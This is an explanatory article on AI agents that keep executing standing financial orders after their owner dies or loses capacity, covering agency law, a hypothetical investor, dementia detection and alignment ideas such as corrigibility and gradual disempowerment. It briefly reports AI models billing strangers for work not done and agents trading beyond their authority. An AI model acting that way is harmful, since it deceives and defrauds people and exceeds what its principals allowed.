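# AI agents that continue standing instructions after their owner dies or becomes incapacitated

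## What happens to an AI agent's orders when its owner is gone

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over time by taking actions such as making payments, trading and sending messages. Its owner can give it a standing instruction, which is an order to do something repeatedly until somebody changes or withdraws the order, such as paying the electricity bill each month or buying more of a fund whenever a dividend arrives. A human employee would eventually learn that the employer had died, but an agent can continue the payments and trades until someone notifies it of the death or a system built to detect the death does so.

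The person for whom a human or AI agent acts is called the principal, and an AI agent's principal is usually its owner. Courts have dealt with the deaths of principals for centuries, but the agents in those cases were people, who could stop, ask the family what to do, or be held responsible for what they had done. AI agents raise questions for both the law of agency and inheritance and the newer field of AI alignment, which studies how to make AI systems do what people want.

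### AI agents that already handle money

Definitions of an AI agent differ from field to field. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes a system that perceives and acts on its environment with some autonomy, using tools to reach specific goals. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, uses a stricter test. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user, break a broad objective such as "make money" into steps, change things in the world rather than only converse, and cope with vague instructions. The survey also borrows a scale that sorts AI agents by the user's role. At one end the user operates the software, near the other end the user only approves what it proposes, and at the very end the user only watches. An AI agent that needs approval for each step therefore stalls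 when the approver dies, while one whose owner only watched carries on as before.

*Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the US broker Robinhood was offering AI trading agents to all of its roughly 29 million customers. More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for AI agents through an earlier, more technical version. Customers type instructions in plain English, including standing ones. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives the example of an order, with no end date, to buy $100 of a stock every time its price falls 2% or more in a day.

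What such an order does after the owner dies depends heavily on whether the owner must approve each trade. According to Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work*, trade approvals are on by default, so the customer reviews each trade before the AI agent places it. The agent therefore stops trading when the owner dies unless the owner had switched approvals off. Owners who keep the default probably don't think about this effect. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, which covered testing by the company's own staff before release, an automation could run as often as every minute and, with approvals off, keep trading until the user paused or deleted it. Robinhood also makes the customer responsible for monitoring the account and checking that the AI agent works as intended. After the customer dies, nobody does this until someone else steps in.

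Even without AI, payments can continue after the payer dies. Pia Farrenkopf of Pontiac, Michigan, had $87,199.80 in her bank account when she left her job in May 2008, according to AP's *Woman whose mummified body found in Pontiac home remembered*. She died at some point in the following years without anyone noticing. CNN (2014) reported that payments kept leaving her account for years and that bills went unpaid only once the money ran out. The bank foreclosed on the house, and in March 2014 a repair crew found her body in the garage. Authorities estimated at the time that she had been dead for at least six years, but this was too long, since AP records a traffic stop in October 2008. An AI agent that reinvests returns may never run out of money to make payments.

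### Ruth and her three million dollars

In a hypothetical case, Ruth has $3 million. She keeps $1 million in a brokerage account and another $1 million in cryptocurrency in self-custody. Self-custody means that she holds the secret keys that control the cryptocurrency herself, without using an exchange or bank. The last $1 million is in a limited liability company of which she is the only member (the legal term for an owner of such a company).

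Ruth's AI agent has access to all three. Its only order is to reinvest every return and spend nothing until she says so. An order like this, with no fixed date for spending to begin, is an accumulation mandate. Ruth dies on day 0, and nobody tells the agent.

Little of this is far-fetched. The brokerage account only requires a customer to have turned approvals off. For the cryptocurrency, PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes wallets made for software that cap how much an AI agent can spend in a session. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the firm's AI agent had raised one business's monthly revenue by 127.7%, while another's was still 3% below its level at purchase. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run an entire business* (Cawley, 2026), published the same month, described a proposal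 under which a business run by AI would need only one human, which is how many Ruth's company has until day 0.

AI agents may not be good at business. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven leading models each got $300, a computer, and instructions to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had no revenue. One had sent strangers more than $12,000 in invoices for work it had not done, and another had put itself in a sleep state for over 40 hours straight.

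Ruth's AI agent has a far easier task, though. It starts with $3 million and only has to reinvest the returns. At an illustrative 5% a year, the money earns $150,000 in the first year. The seven models in the experiment together used about $2,800 of computing in three days. At that rate, each would use roughly $49,000 a year, about a third of what Ruth's money earns. The agent can therefore cover its computing costs even if it can't run a profitable business. Before costs and taxes, $3 million at 5% grows to about $4.9 million after ten years and about $13 million after thirty.

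### Ability, authority and duty to act

When its owner dies or becomes incapacitated, an AI agent keeps running just as it did the day before. Its ability to act doesn't settle whether the law permits it to act or whether it should, and those two questions can also have different answers.

Whether an agent can keep acting after its owner is gone depends on keys, passwords, settings and running costs. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about an imaginary technical standard of 2035, looks at AI agents on a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions. Hu and Fangting point out that keys don't expire when their holder dies, and that no rule of the network distinguishes a dead owner from a sleeping one. Although the standard is fictional, this is how these ledgers work today. A brokerage account differs because the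 company that runs it can block trading once it learns of the death.

Authority is the legal question of whether what the AI agent does counts as Ruth's own act and binds her property. It is separate from the ability to act. For example, a burglar may have the combination to a safe when the executor who is entitled to open it does not. Ability and authority can differ even while the owner is alive. The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026) reports that FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, has warned that AI agents can trade beyond their authority.

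When someone dies, a personal representative takes charge of their estate, which is the property they leave behind. According to *Appoint a Personal Representative*, from the IRS, the US tax agency, this is usually an executor named in the will, or an administrator appointed by a court when there is no will or no executor able and willing to serve. The representative collects the assets, pays the creditors and distributes what remains, according to the IRS's *General responsibilities of an estate administrator*. The representative can act once the court issues a document authorizing them to do so.

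Court proceedings over an estate generally open 30 to 90 days after the death, so Ruth's AI agent may well run for a month or more before anyone has formal charge of her property. An automation that runs every minute would run 43,200 times in 30 days.

The other is a conflict of instructions, because the representative has to pay money out and the AI agent has an order to spend nothing. Taxes alone soon cause this conflict. The IRS treats income that arrives after death as the estate's income and requires a return once the estate's assets produce more than $600 in a year. If Ruth's 5% all came in as interest and dividends, it would pass $600 on the second day.

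The AI agent cannot become the new owner, because only a legal person can own property and the agent is not one. A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are legal persons, and so are companies, which is why Ruth's company can hold $1 million in its own name and continues to exist after she dies. Lindsey Schromen-Wawrin and Michelle Newman write in a 2019 Taylor & Francis chapter that Western law generally divides things into persons and property. Under that division, the software, or Ruth's right to use it, is property, so the representative collects it along with her other assets.

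The remaining question is what the AI agent ought to do, and neither its passwords nor the law settles that. Suppose the company owns a building and the insurance runs out on day 3. The AI agent is able to renew the policy, but Ruth's order forbids spending, and her death has put the agent's legal authority in doubt. Still, whoever inherits the building would surely want it insured.

Alignment researchers call an AI intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, and corrigible if it helps its principal correct it, change it or shut it down. While Ruth is alive, these two properties work well together. Her order to spend nothing, taken literally, forbids paying for the computing that the AI agent runs on. An intent-aligned agent would conclude that she did not mean that, or would ask her. If it guessed wrong, she could correct it, and a corrigible agent would accept the correction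 without resisting or hiding anything.

Both definitions refer to a principal, and on day 0 the principal is gone. Hu and Fangting, drawing on earlier work by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, treat alignment as an incomplete contract, in which no instruction covers every case and the principal fills the gaps by watching for drift and correcting it. After the principal dies, the software still treats the instruction as in force, but the person who made the corrections is gone. Ruth's order is a particularly bad one to be left with because it runs "until she says so", and she can no longer say anything. An intent-aligned AI agent can rely only on her last known wishes, and the definition of a corrigible agent does not specify whose corrections it should now accept.

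### An obedient AI with no living owner

The clearest published statement of the problem is in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay its own server costs. Such a system could easily outlive its owner, and if it caused harm years after the owner's death, nobody responsible could be found. They propose treating personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can take apart, instead of asking what an AI really is. A society could then give an AI agent some of the duties without the full rights of a human being. For example, courts could proceed against the software itself, much as maritime courts proceed against ships.

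When Ruth dies, the law has a procedure for finding someone to take charge of her estate. Her AI agent becomes ownerless only if that procedure fails, for example because nobody comes forward or nobody learns that the cryptocurrency exists. An ownerless AI agent is one that still operates although no living person or organisation controls it or can be found to answer for it. Ruth's agent can be a problem even if it harms no one physically, because it may keep $3 million from her heirs and creditors for decades.

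Some designers want AI agents to keep working after their owners die. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), another piece of speculative design, describes an AI agent that acts under a will. The owner first completes a long interview about what the agent may say, what funds it may use and how long it may operate. The agent receives the money after others attest to the death. Ruth made no such choice. Her agent continues because nobody stopped it, which is poor evidence that she wanted it to.

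Ruth's case also bears on the worry about gradual disempowerment, which Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe as people losing influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces them, with no revolt by the machines. They argue that these systems have served people fairly well partly because they could not run without people, and that once they can, making each AI follow its designer's intentions will not be enough to keep them serving people. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise says that people may keep nominal authority and lose effective influence without a single misaligned act. An obedient AI with a dead owner is a test case because it has not malfunctioned in any ordinary sense. Ruth's AI agent deceives nobody and seizes nothing, yet no living person decides what happens to the $3 million. One fortune of that size hardly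 matters to an economy, but many might, particularly if AI agents that never stop saving came to own a growing share of wealth, which is a separate argument. The loss of influence would also have to last. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, and on day 60 a court can still appoint someone to take Ruth's property out of the AI agent's control.

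## How legal authority to act ends at the owner's death

The law of agency, which governs when one person's acts count as another's, determines whether the orders that Ruth's AI agent places after her death bind her estate. Suppose first that Ruth had asked her nephew Daniel, instead of an AI agent, to manage her brokerage account.

American courts often take the rules of agency from the *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), published by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Institute's Restatements summarize case law but are not themselves law. Under the Restatement, agency requires two people to agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. If Daniel is Ruth's agent, he has actual authority, which is the legal power to bind Ruth that comes from what she has told him. He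 has it only if he reasonably believes, at the moment he acts, that Ruth wants him to do what he is doing.

### The older rule and the newer one

Under the older rule, Daniel's authority ends the instant Ruth dies, even if nobody knows she is dead. Section 120 of the Institute's previous Restatement took this position. The law review article *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?* (1983) quotes the section as ending the agent's authority "without notice to him", with possible exceptions for special cases such as dealings in checks.

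The rule can harm people who did nothing wrong. In *Weber v. Bridgman*, decided by the New York Court of Appeals in 1889, Paul Weber had gone abroad and given a man named Hartwig a power of attorney. Bridgman, unaware that Weber had since died, paid Hartwig about $2,071 to clear a mortgage that Weber held. Hartwig knew of the death. The court held that the payment did not bind Weber's estate, because there can be no agent without a principal and because anyone who deals with an agent takes the risk that the principal has died. The judges also thought Bridgman was careless, since the power of attorney was not recent and Bridgman had never dealt with Hartwig before.

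Vermont's court had reached the same result fifteen years earlier in *Davis v. Windsor Savings Bank*, although it acknowledged that the civil law, the tradition continental Europe took from Rome, had the opposite rule. Under that rule, what an agent did in good faith before hearing of the death bound the heirs.

Section 3.07 of the current Restatement is closer to the civil law. Ruth's death ends Daniel's actual authority only once he has notice of it. Her death also ends his authority as against a third party, such as the broker, once that party has notice. If Daniel buys shares on day 10 and neither he nor the broker has notice of her death, the purchase binds the estate.

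Some states had this rule long before 2006. Montana enacted it in 1895, and the Montana Code Annotated's *Circumstances That Terminate Agency Not Coupled With Interest* (2023) still ends an agency at the principal's death only for people who have notice of the death. California's *Probate Code section 4304* protects anyone who acts in good faith under a power of attorney without actually knowing of the principal's death, and makes their actions binding on the heirs. Arizona's *14-5504. Revocation; termination; effect; notice* does the same for durable powers of attorney, which remain in effect if the principal loses mental capacity.

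Each rule leaves an innocent party with the loss. The older rule protects heirs from deals that no living person wanted, and the newer one protects people who could not have known of the death. The newer rule seems fairer for human agents, partly because they usually learn of the death soon. Daniel, for example, would probably hear of his aunt's death within days.

### Powers that last longer than actual authority

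Suppose Daniel learns of Ruth's death on day 3 but keeps trading, and the broker doesn't learn of it until day 15. Daniel no longer has actual authority, but until day 15 the broker can still rely on his apparent authority. This is an agent's power to bind a principal when the principal's conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe the agent is authorized. Here, Ruth told the broker to take Daniel's orders, and the broker has had no reason to doubt that he can still give them.

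Under section 3.11, the end of actual authority doesn't by itself end apparent authority, which lasts until the broker can no longer reasonably believe that Daniel has Ruth's permission. Daniel's trades up to day 14 therefore bind the estate. The estate can pursue Daniel for the loss, because an agent has a duty to act only within his actual authority. Under these rules, Bridgman would have had a much better case in 1889, although a court might still have found it unreasonable to rely on an old document from a stranger.

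Another exception is a power given as security, the current Restatement's term for what older cases call a power coupled with an interest. Suppose Ruth had borrowed from her broker and agreed that it could sell her shares if she failed to repay. The broker holds that power to protect itself rather than to act for her, so the power survives her death for as long as the debt remains. Her AI agent has no such power, since it can't own property and so has no interest to protect. The company that supplies the agent might hold a power to collect unpaid fees, but this would not let the agent manage the rest of her money.

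Section 4-405 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have enacted, sets a separate rule for banks. Under the Massachusetts version, *Section 4-405*, a bank keeps its authority to pay after a customer dies until it knows of the death and has had a reasonable opportunity to act on that knowledge. Even after it knows, the bank may keep paying checks for ten days after the death unless someone claiming an interest in the account orders it to stop.

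The ten days run from the date of death, not from the day the bank learns of it, so a bank that learns on day 15 has no extra time. They cover only checks that the customer wrote on or before the day of death, which excludes any payment an AI agent starts afterwards. The section deals with banks and the items they pay or collect, so it does not directly address share trades.

### Whether software is a tool or an agent

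If an AI agent replaces Daniel, it is unclear whether agency law applies. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) quotes the Restatement's official commentary: "At present, computer programs are instrumentalities of the persons who use them." On this reading, the AI agent is Ruth's tool, and its orders are hers, just as a letter from her typewriter would be. Kleinberger (2011) takes the same view in a textbook, even of programs that stand between two parties to a deal.

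Statutes on electronic contracts use the word "agent", but they don't make software an agent in the sense that Daniel is one. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 defines an electronic agent as a program that acts without a person reviewing each step. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, this definition seems broad enough to cover modern AI agents. Under the Act, a court can't refuse to enforce a contract merely because an electronic agent made it, if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, similarly allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. These laws establish that people can make contracts through software, but they don't settle whether an order sent on day 20 is attributable to a woman who died on day 0.

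The most important recent case also supports the tool reading. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser whose assistant can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking, and won an order to stop the assistant. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, overturned that order. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the judges reasoned that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the assistant's help. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) quotes their description of the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The digital rights group EFF, which had filed a brief in the case, agreed that the user operates the tool.

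The ruling is narrow. ZwillGen points out that it concerned a preliminary order under the hacking laws and did not decide who is liable for an AI agent under other areas of law, and that the judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on the subject. Its reasoning also assumes that there is a user. On day 20, Ruth's AI agent is still sending orders, but Ruth, whose tool it was, has been dead for almost three weeks.

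There is a reasonable case for treating AI agents as legal agents. Kolt notes that the Restatement's words "at present" leave room for the rule to change, and that its drafters cited only one article for the rule without mentioning scholars who disagreed. One of them, John Fischer, had argued that if people use a computer as they would use a human agent, the law should treat it as one. Matthew Scherer later added that agency law already accounts for agents using their own judgment and sometimes departing from instructions, which fits AI agents better than simple tools such as typewriters. Kolt suggests that agency might be a matter of degree, so the case for applying agency law grows as software becomes more autonomous.

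The lawyer Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) that software can't consent to a relationship, so the mutual agreement that creates an agency is missing. Agency law also disciplines agents by threatening them with lost pay and lawsuits, but these threats don't deter software. Desai and Riedl propose using agency law to identify problems and engineering to prevent them. For example, a broker can refuse an AI agent's orders because the agent can trade only through an interface that the broker controls.

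Shawn Bayern, a law professor whose book *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) Kolt quotes, also finds agency law unsuited to software. Bayern thinks it needlessly complicates the law's response when an algorithm does something unexpected, and creates new ambiguities it can't resolve well. Many of its rules concern the agent's own liability, and these make no sense for software, which can't be liable. Ruth's case supports Bayern's point, because section 3.07 depends on what the agent has notice of, and it's hard to say what that means for a program.

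### Whose knowledge counts

A person has notice of a fact if they know it, if someone has properly told them, or if they have reason to know it. Suppose that on day 4 a condolence message reaches an inbox that Ruth's AI agent reads. Daniel would understand from the message that Ruth had died, but the AI agent may process it and keep buying shares. Kolt writes that it is unclear how a court would determine what an AI agent "knows", and that researchers have not settled the question either. A court could avoid that question by judging AI agents by objective standards, as the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt cites, propose. It would then ask only whether a reasonable human agent with the same message would have realized that Ruth was dead.

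If the software is a tool, there is no need to ask what it knew. Section 3.07 then applies to the broker, because a broker that buys and sells for a customer is the customer's agent. The broker's authority to trade for Ruth ends when it has notice of her death. A broker is a legal person, and its letters and phone records can show what it knew and when.

One objection is that Ruth couldn't place an order after she died, even through a tool. Contract law has traditionally treated an offer as lapsing when the person who made it dies, whether or not the other side knows. The answer depends on which act counts as Ruth's. If each order is a new act, there was nobody to perform it on day 20. If her act was to set up the standing instruction and tell the broker to accept what the software sent, she acted while alive, and the broker was carrying out her order late. The second view fits better with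 how such accounts work, but no court is bound to adopt it.

In *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a 2026 commentary on the Amazon case, Wu proposes asking instead whose errand the AI agent was running. This test works well for choosing between a living user and a software company, which is what Wu designed it for. It works less well after a death, because one could argue either that Ruth's errand of growing her savings continues for her heirs or that it ended with her.

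### Ruth's brokerage account from day 1 to day 40

In a hypothetical case, Ruth dies on day 0. Her AI agent, which does not need approval for trades, trades every day until day 40. Her daughter telephones the broker on day 15, and a court appoints a personal representative on day 40. On one day in this period, the agent sells a fund and reinvests the $200,000 proceeds in a single company, as Ruth's instruction allowed. The company's shares then fall by a quarter, and the representative wants someone else to cover the $50,000 loss.

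The seller of the shares is a stranger on an exchange who will almost certainly keep the money, so in practice either the estate or the broker bears the loss. Only losses from trades made after Ruth's death are in dispute. The estate bears any loss on shares she bought while alive, as any other owner would.

| Day of the losing trade | Older rule | Newer rule, AI agent as tool | Newer rule, AI agent as agent |
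|---|---|---|---|
| Days 1 to 14 (broker does not know) | Broker | Estate | Estate |
| Days 15 to 39 (broker knows) | Broker | Broker | Broker |
| Day 40 (representative in charge) | Broker, unless the representative adopts the trade | Broker, unless the representative adopts the trade | Broker, unless the representative adopts the trade |

The outcome of a trade on day 10 depends far more on whether the older or newer rule applies than on whether the AI is treated as a tool or an agent. Under the older rule, all authority ended on day 0, so the broker traded without permission and would have to restore the account. Under the newer rule, the estate pays however the AI is classified, because the broker had no notice. A customer agreement could change the result under the older rule, for example by making the estate liable for every trade made before the firm learns of a death.

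The tool and agent readings differ if the AI agent read the condolence message on day 4. On the agent reading, it may have had notice of the death, which would have ended its actual authority. Apparent authority would still protect the broker, so the estate would bear the day 10 loss. The estate could have recovered the $50,000 from Daniel, but an AI agent has no money and can't be sued. On the tool reading, the message changes nothing unless it also reached the broker.

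A trade on day 20 does not bind the estate on any of these readings. The broker has known about Ruth's death for five days, so its authority has ended and it can't reasonably believe anyone else still has her permission. If the daughter had never called, the newer rule would make the estate pay for the same trade.

Day 15 itself is the difficult case. Banks get a reasonable opportunity to act after they learn of a death, but section 3.07 has no such allowance for brokers. If the broker takes an hour to freeze the account, an automation that runs every minute can place 60 more orders. A court might well apply the banks' rule to brokers, though it isn't required to.

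On day 40 the representative can stop the AI agent and can also ratify, or adopt, trades that did not bind the estate. In *Weber v. Bridgman* the court held that ratification requires knowledge of the facts. The widow had received a scrap of diary that listed $2,071 next to the wrong street name, and the court held that she could not have approved a payment she knew nothing about. Ruth's representative would have a complete trading record and could use it to decide carefully which trades to adopt.

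Suppose that one of the broker's trades after day 15 lost $50,000 and another gained $60,000. A representative who could decide trade by trade would keep the gain and leave the broker with the loss. Agency law generally resists this kind of choice because, as Desai and Riedl explain, nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep good deals and disown bad ones. A court might make the representative accept or reject the trades together, but it could also decide that a broker that kept trading for a customer it knew was dead doesn't deserve that help.

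### Claims against the companies behind the software

The estate might instead sue the company that built or ran the AI agent. According to Baker McKenzie, a California law enacted in 2025 bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that others were partly at fault. Desai and Riedl describe a similar outcome in Canada, where a tribunal held Air Canada to a price that its chatbot had promised and rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what its agents said. The company behind Ruth's agent would have a better argument than Air Canada had, because the agent did exactly what she had told it to do.

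Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. After a death, this suggests holding the companies liable, since Ruth can no longer prevent anything. A broker or AI company could ask every customer to confirm their standing instructions once a month. This check probably wouldn't have prevented a trade on day 10, but it would have prevented one on day 400.

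Companies have little reason under section 3.07 to run such a check, because a broker stays protected as long as it hasn't heard of the death. If nobody tells an AI agent about the death, it may have no notice for decades, and on a literal reading its authority would last just as long. A court could use two provisions of the Restatement to avoid this. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree, and ten years without a word from Ruth might be enough. Apparent authority lasts only while the broker reasonably believes the agent still has authority, which becomes harder to argue with each year that a customer doesn't log in, answer a letter or withdraw money.

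## When the owner is alive but losing mental capacity

Suppose Ruth is alive but has dementia and is slowly losing her mental capacity, which is the ability to understand a decision and make it. Her decline may take ten years, and unlike death, it has no single date that a certificate can prove. Her capacity varies by task, so she may choose birthday presents sensibly long after she can no longer compare two mortgages. It also varies within a day, so she may understand her investments on Monday morning but not that evening. She can also still send her AI agent new orders, some of which may contradict what she wanted when she was well.

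### How incapacity ends authority

Agency law assumes that the principal can control the agent. Meiklejohn explains in the *Indiana Law Journal* that a principal who can't understand what an agent does can't approve or reject it, so in theory the agent should have no authority. The previous Restatement took this view and, according to *Does the Agency Die When the Principal Becomes Mentally Incapacitated?*, gave incapacity the same effect as death for as long as the incapacity lasted. American courts nevertheless upheld the agent's acts in many cases.

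In *Drew v Nunn* (1879), the English Court of Appeal had to decide who pays when nobody knows about the incapacity. A husband had let a shopkeeper understand that his wife could buy on his credit, and then became insane. She kept buying, and when he recovered he refused to pay. The court held that his insanity had ended her authority but that he still owed the money, because he had led the shopkeeper to trust her and had never withdrawn that assurance.

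In *Yonge v Toynbee* (1910), solicitors had taken steps in a lawsuit without knowing that their client had been certified insane. The court made them pay the other side's costs, because people who act for someone else impliedly promise that they have authority to do so. Hill (2026) reports in *Solicitor issuing claim without authority (Collatory Case)* that the High Court relied on the case again this year. The rule is harsh on innocent solicitors, but it gives the other side somebody to recover costs from, which they would not have if the agent were an AI.

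In a more recent English case, *Blankley*, a client suing over medical negligence regained capacity in May 2005 and lost it again in February 2007. Her opponents argued that the second loss had ended her contract with her solicitors, which put £185,000 of costs in dispute. According to Today's Conveyancer, the High Court accepted that incapacity ends an agent's authority automatically and immediately. But it held that the contract survives, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2015. Nash (2015), in *Recognising the practicalities in Blankley*, welcomed this as common sense, since a court-appointed deputy can restore the solicitors' authority without a new contract. Ruth's contracts with her broker and her AI company might survive in the same way, which would leave her AI agent running while nobody had authority to instruct it.

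The current American rule, section 3.08 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, is less strict. Ruth's loss of capacity ends an agent's authority only for acts she can no longer do herself, and only once the agent has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has found her incapable. Ruth's daughter could end the broker's authority by phoning to report her mother's death, but phoning to say that her mother seems confused would probably have no effect, so the AI agent's trades could keep binding Ruth for years. The rule does prevent a relative from freezing her account by passing on a rumour.

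### Durable powers of attorney

A durable power of attorney reverses the common-law rule. Ruth, the principal, signs it while she is well, and the person it names (the attorney, who needn't be a lawyer) keeps authority after she loses capacity, though not after she dies. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), a model for state legislatures, makes a power durable unless it expressly says otherwise. The New Hampshire General Court's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2017) adopts that rule unchanged. New York has the same default, and under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-1501A* the attorney's acts bind the principal as if she still had capacity. The Michigan Legislature's *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2023) is stricter, making a power durable only if the principal signs it with certain formalities.

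Ruth's standing instruction almost certainly isn't a durable power of attorney by itself. The uniform Act requires the attorney to be a "person", which software is not, so she cannot validly appoint her AI agent as her attorney.

A lawyer might argue that Ruth appointed the company behind the software instead. The company is legally a person, the Act accepts electronic signatures, and a document can be a power of attorney without using those words. On this argument, clicking "I agree" could have created a power that lasts through her dementia. The company would have good reason to resist, because someone holding a power of attorney must act in good faith and follow the principal's reasonable expectations, and the document can't remove those duties. Customer terms like Robinhood's, which make the customer responsible for watching the account, also suggest that the company never agreed to act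 for her.

In practice, Ruth's order may outlast her capacity because nobody gives the broker the notice that section 3.08 requires. The order would then stay in force with nobody able to change it. She would do better to name a human attorney, such as her nephew Daniel, and let him use the AI agent.

Daniel could then tell the AI agent to pay for a carer, sell shares or stop, if the power covers those subjects. The uniform Act requires express permission in the document for other orders, including making gifts, rewriting a trust and changing who inherits an account. Because he is a nephew rather than a spouse, ancestor or descendant, he can't use the power to give himself her property unless the document allows it. He also remains responsible for the software. The Act protects an attorney who carefully chooses and monitors another person to do some of the work, but the AI agent isn't a person,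 so a court might well treat its trades as Daniel's own.

A court may later appoint a guardian to manage Ruth's property. Under the uniform Act, Daniel keeps his authority unless the court limits it, but he must account to the guardian. In Florida, according to Public.Law's *Fla. Stat. 709.2109*, starting a court case about the principal's capacity suspends the attorney's authority until the court decides otherwise. The principal's parents, spouse, children and grandchildren are exempt unless someone also files a sworn motion. Daniel would lose his authority on the day of the petition, but the AI agent would keep following its last order.

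Some people prefer a "springing" power, which starts only when they lose capacity, but it can fail to start when needed. Greenleaf Trust's *Agents Amending Trusts* (2026) describes a Kentucky case in which a court had appointed a guardian for a woman and two or three physicians had found her incapable. Her attorney still had no power, because the document set a narrower condition that nobody had met. Ruth couldn't solve this by having her AI agent certify her incapacity, since the uniform Act also gives that job to persons.

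### What financial records show before a diagnosis

As many as 7.4 million older Americans with cognitive impairment manage their household's money, according to an estimate cited in *A scoping review of financial decision-making measures in midlife and beyond*. Handling money is often one of the first abilities to fail, so financial records can show signs of dementia years before a doctor diagnoses it.

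Nicholas, Langa and colleagues (2021), in *Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias*, linked credit records to claims from Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. They studied 81,364 people who lived alone, because a healthy spouse could hide the problem by taking over the bills. Of these, 27,302 had a dementia diagnosis. Six years before diagnosis, 7.7% of this group had a payment at least 30 days overdue, compared with 7.3% of similar people who were never diagnosed. Just after diagnosis, the figures were 7.9% and 6.9%. The researchers found no such early rise before arthritis, glaucoma or hip fractures, which suggests that the cause was failing memory and judgment rather than general poor health.

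In *The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders*, Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) tracked the finances of 2.4 million people, including couples. They matched records by Social Security number, which is more reliable than the birth dates and addresses that Nicholas and colleagues used. Missed payments were already more common seven years before diagnosis. The rate was 1.0 percentage point above its 7.6% baseline two years before diagnosis and 1.5 to 2.2 points above it in the final year. For people living alone, the effect a year before diagnosis was more than twice as large as Nicholas and colleagues had found. Credit card trouble began about six years before diagnosis and mortgage trouble about three, perhaps partly because more people pay mortgages automatically.

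Bank records contain more detail than credit files. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared 16,742 customers of a large British bank, whose attorneys had reported their loss of financial capacity to the bank, with 50,226 similar customers. On average, the first group was already spending more on charity, insurance and household bills ten years before their attorneys registered. Their spending on travel fell eight years before registration, on hobbies seven years before, and on self-care, such as clothes, six years before. Financial errors, such as lost cards and forgotten PINs, appeared only in the last two years. The study relied on attorneys' reports, not medical diagnoses, and some of the comparison group probably had undetected dementia.

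### What an AI agent could detect

These differences between groups are too small to identify individuals. Suppose an AI agent raised an alarm whenever a payment was 30 days late. According to Gresenz and colleagues, about 28 in every 1,000 people aged 75 to 84 receive a dementia diagnosis in a given year. At their rates of late payment, two or three of those 28 would have an overdue payment in any one quarter before diagnosis, and so would about 74 of the other 972. The agent would raise almost thirty false alarms for each correct one, and would miss about nine in ten of the people who would be diagnosed.

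The British data suggest that an AI agent could do better by combining many signs, but Trendl and colleagues did not test how well their measures would identify one person. An AI agent may also hide some of the signs. Mariel Deutsch, a neurologist quoted in Fortune (2024), often hears that a husband or wife noticed the problem only after a late fee or a call from the bank. If Ruth's AI agent pays her bills on time, her credit stays healthy, but without late fees or calls from the bank, her family may notice the problem later.

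Automation can also protect her. Whittaker (2026), in *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?*, reports newer work by Nicholas, who found that people lost savings and investments before they lost houses and cars. Nicholas attributes this to the constant decisions that investments require. An AI agent that only reinvests takes most of those decisions away from Ruth, so her accumulation mandate might save her from years of mistakes.

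An AI agent's best evidence of its owner's decline might be how she talks to it. She might ask the same question five times in an afternoon, or give an order and forget it within the hour. Asking her whether her memory is failing would not be enough. In *Analysis of agreement between measures of subjective cognitive impairment and probable dementia*, people's own reports identified about 63% of those with probable dementia, and only 44% among the most educated. Nicholas adds that people in early decline often become overconfident about money.

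Since most alarms would be false, the first response should do little harm if it is mistaken. The AI agent could hold an unusual payment overnight and ask Ruth about it again in the morning. If the signs persisted, it could alert a trusted contact whom she had chosen while well. But even a correct alert reveals something close to a medical diagnosis, and a mistaken one could lead a relative to seek guardianship. The bank's customers had agreed to research on anonymous records, which is very different from letting software report on them to their children.

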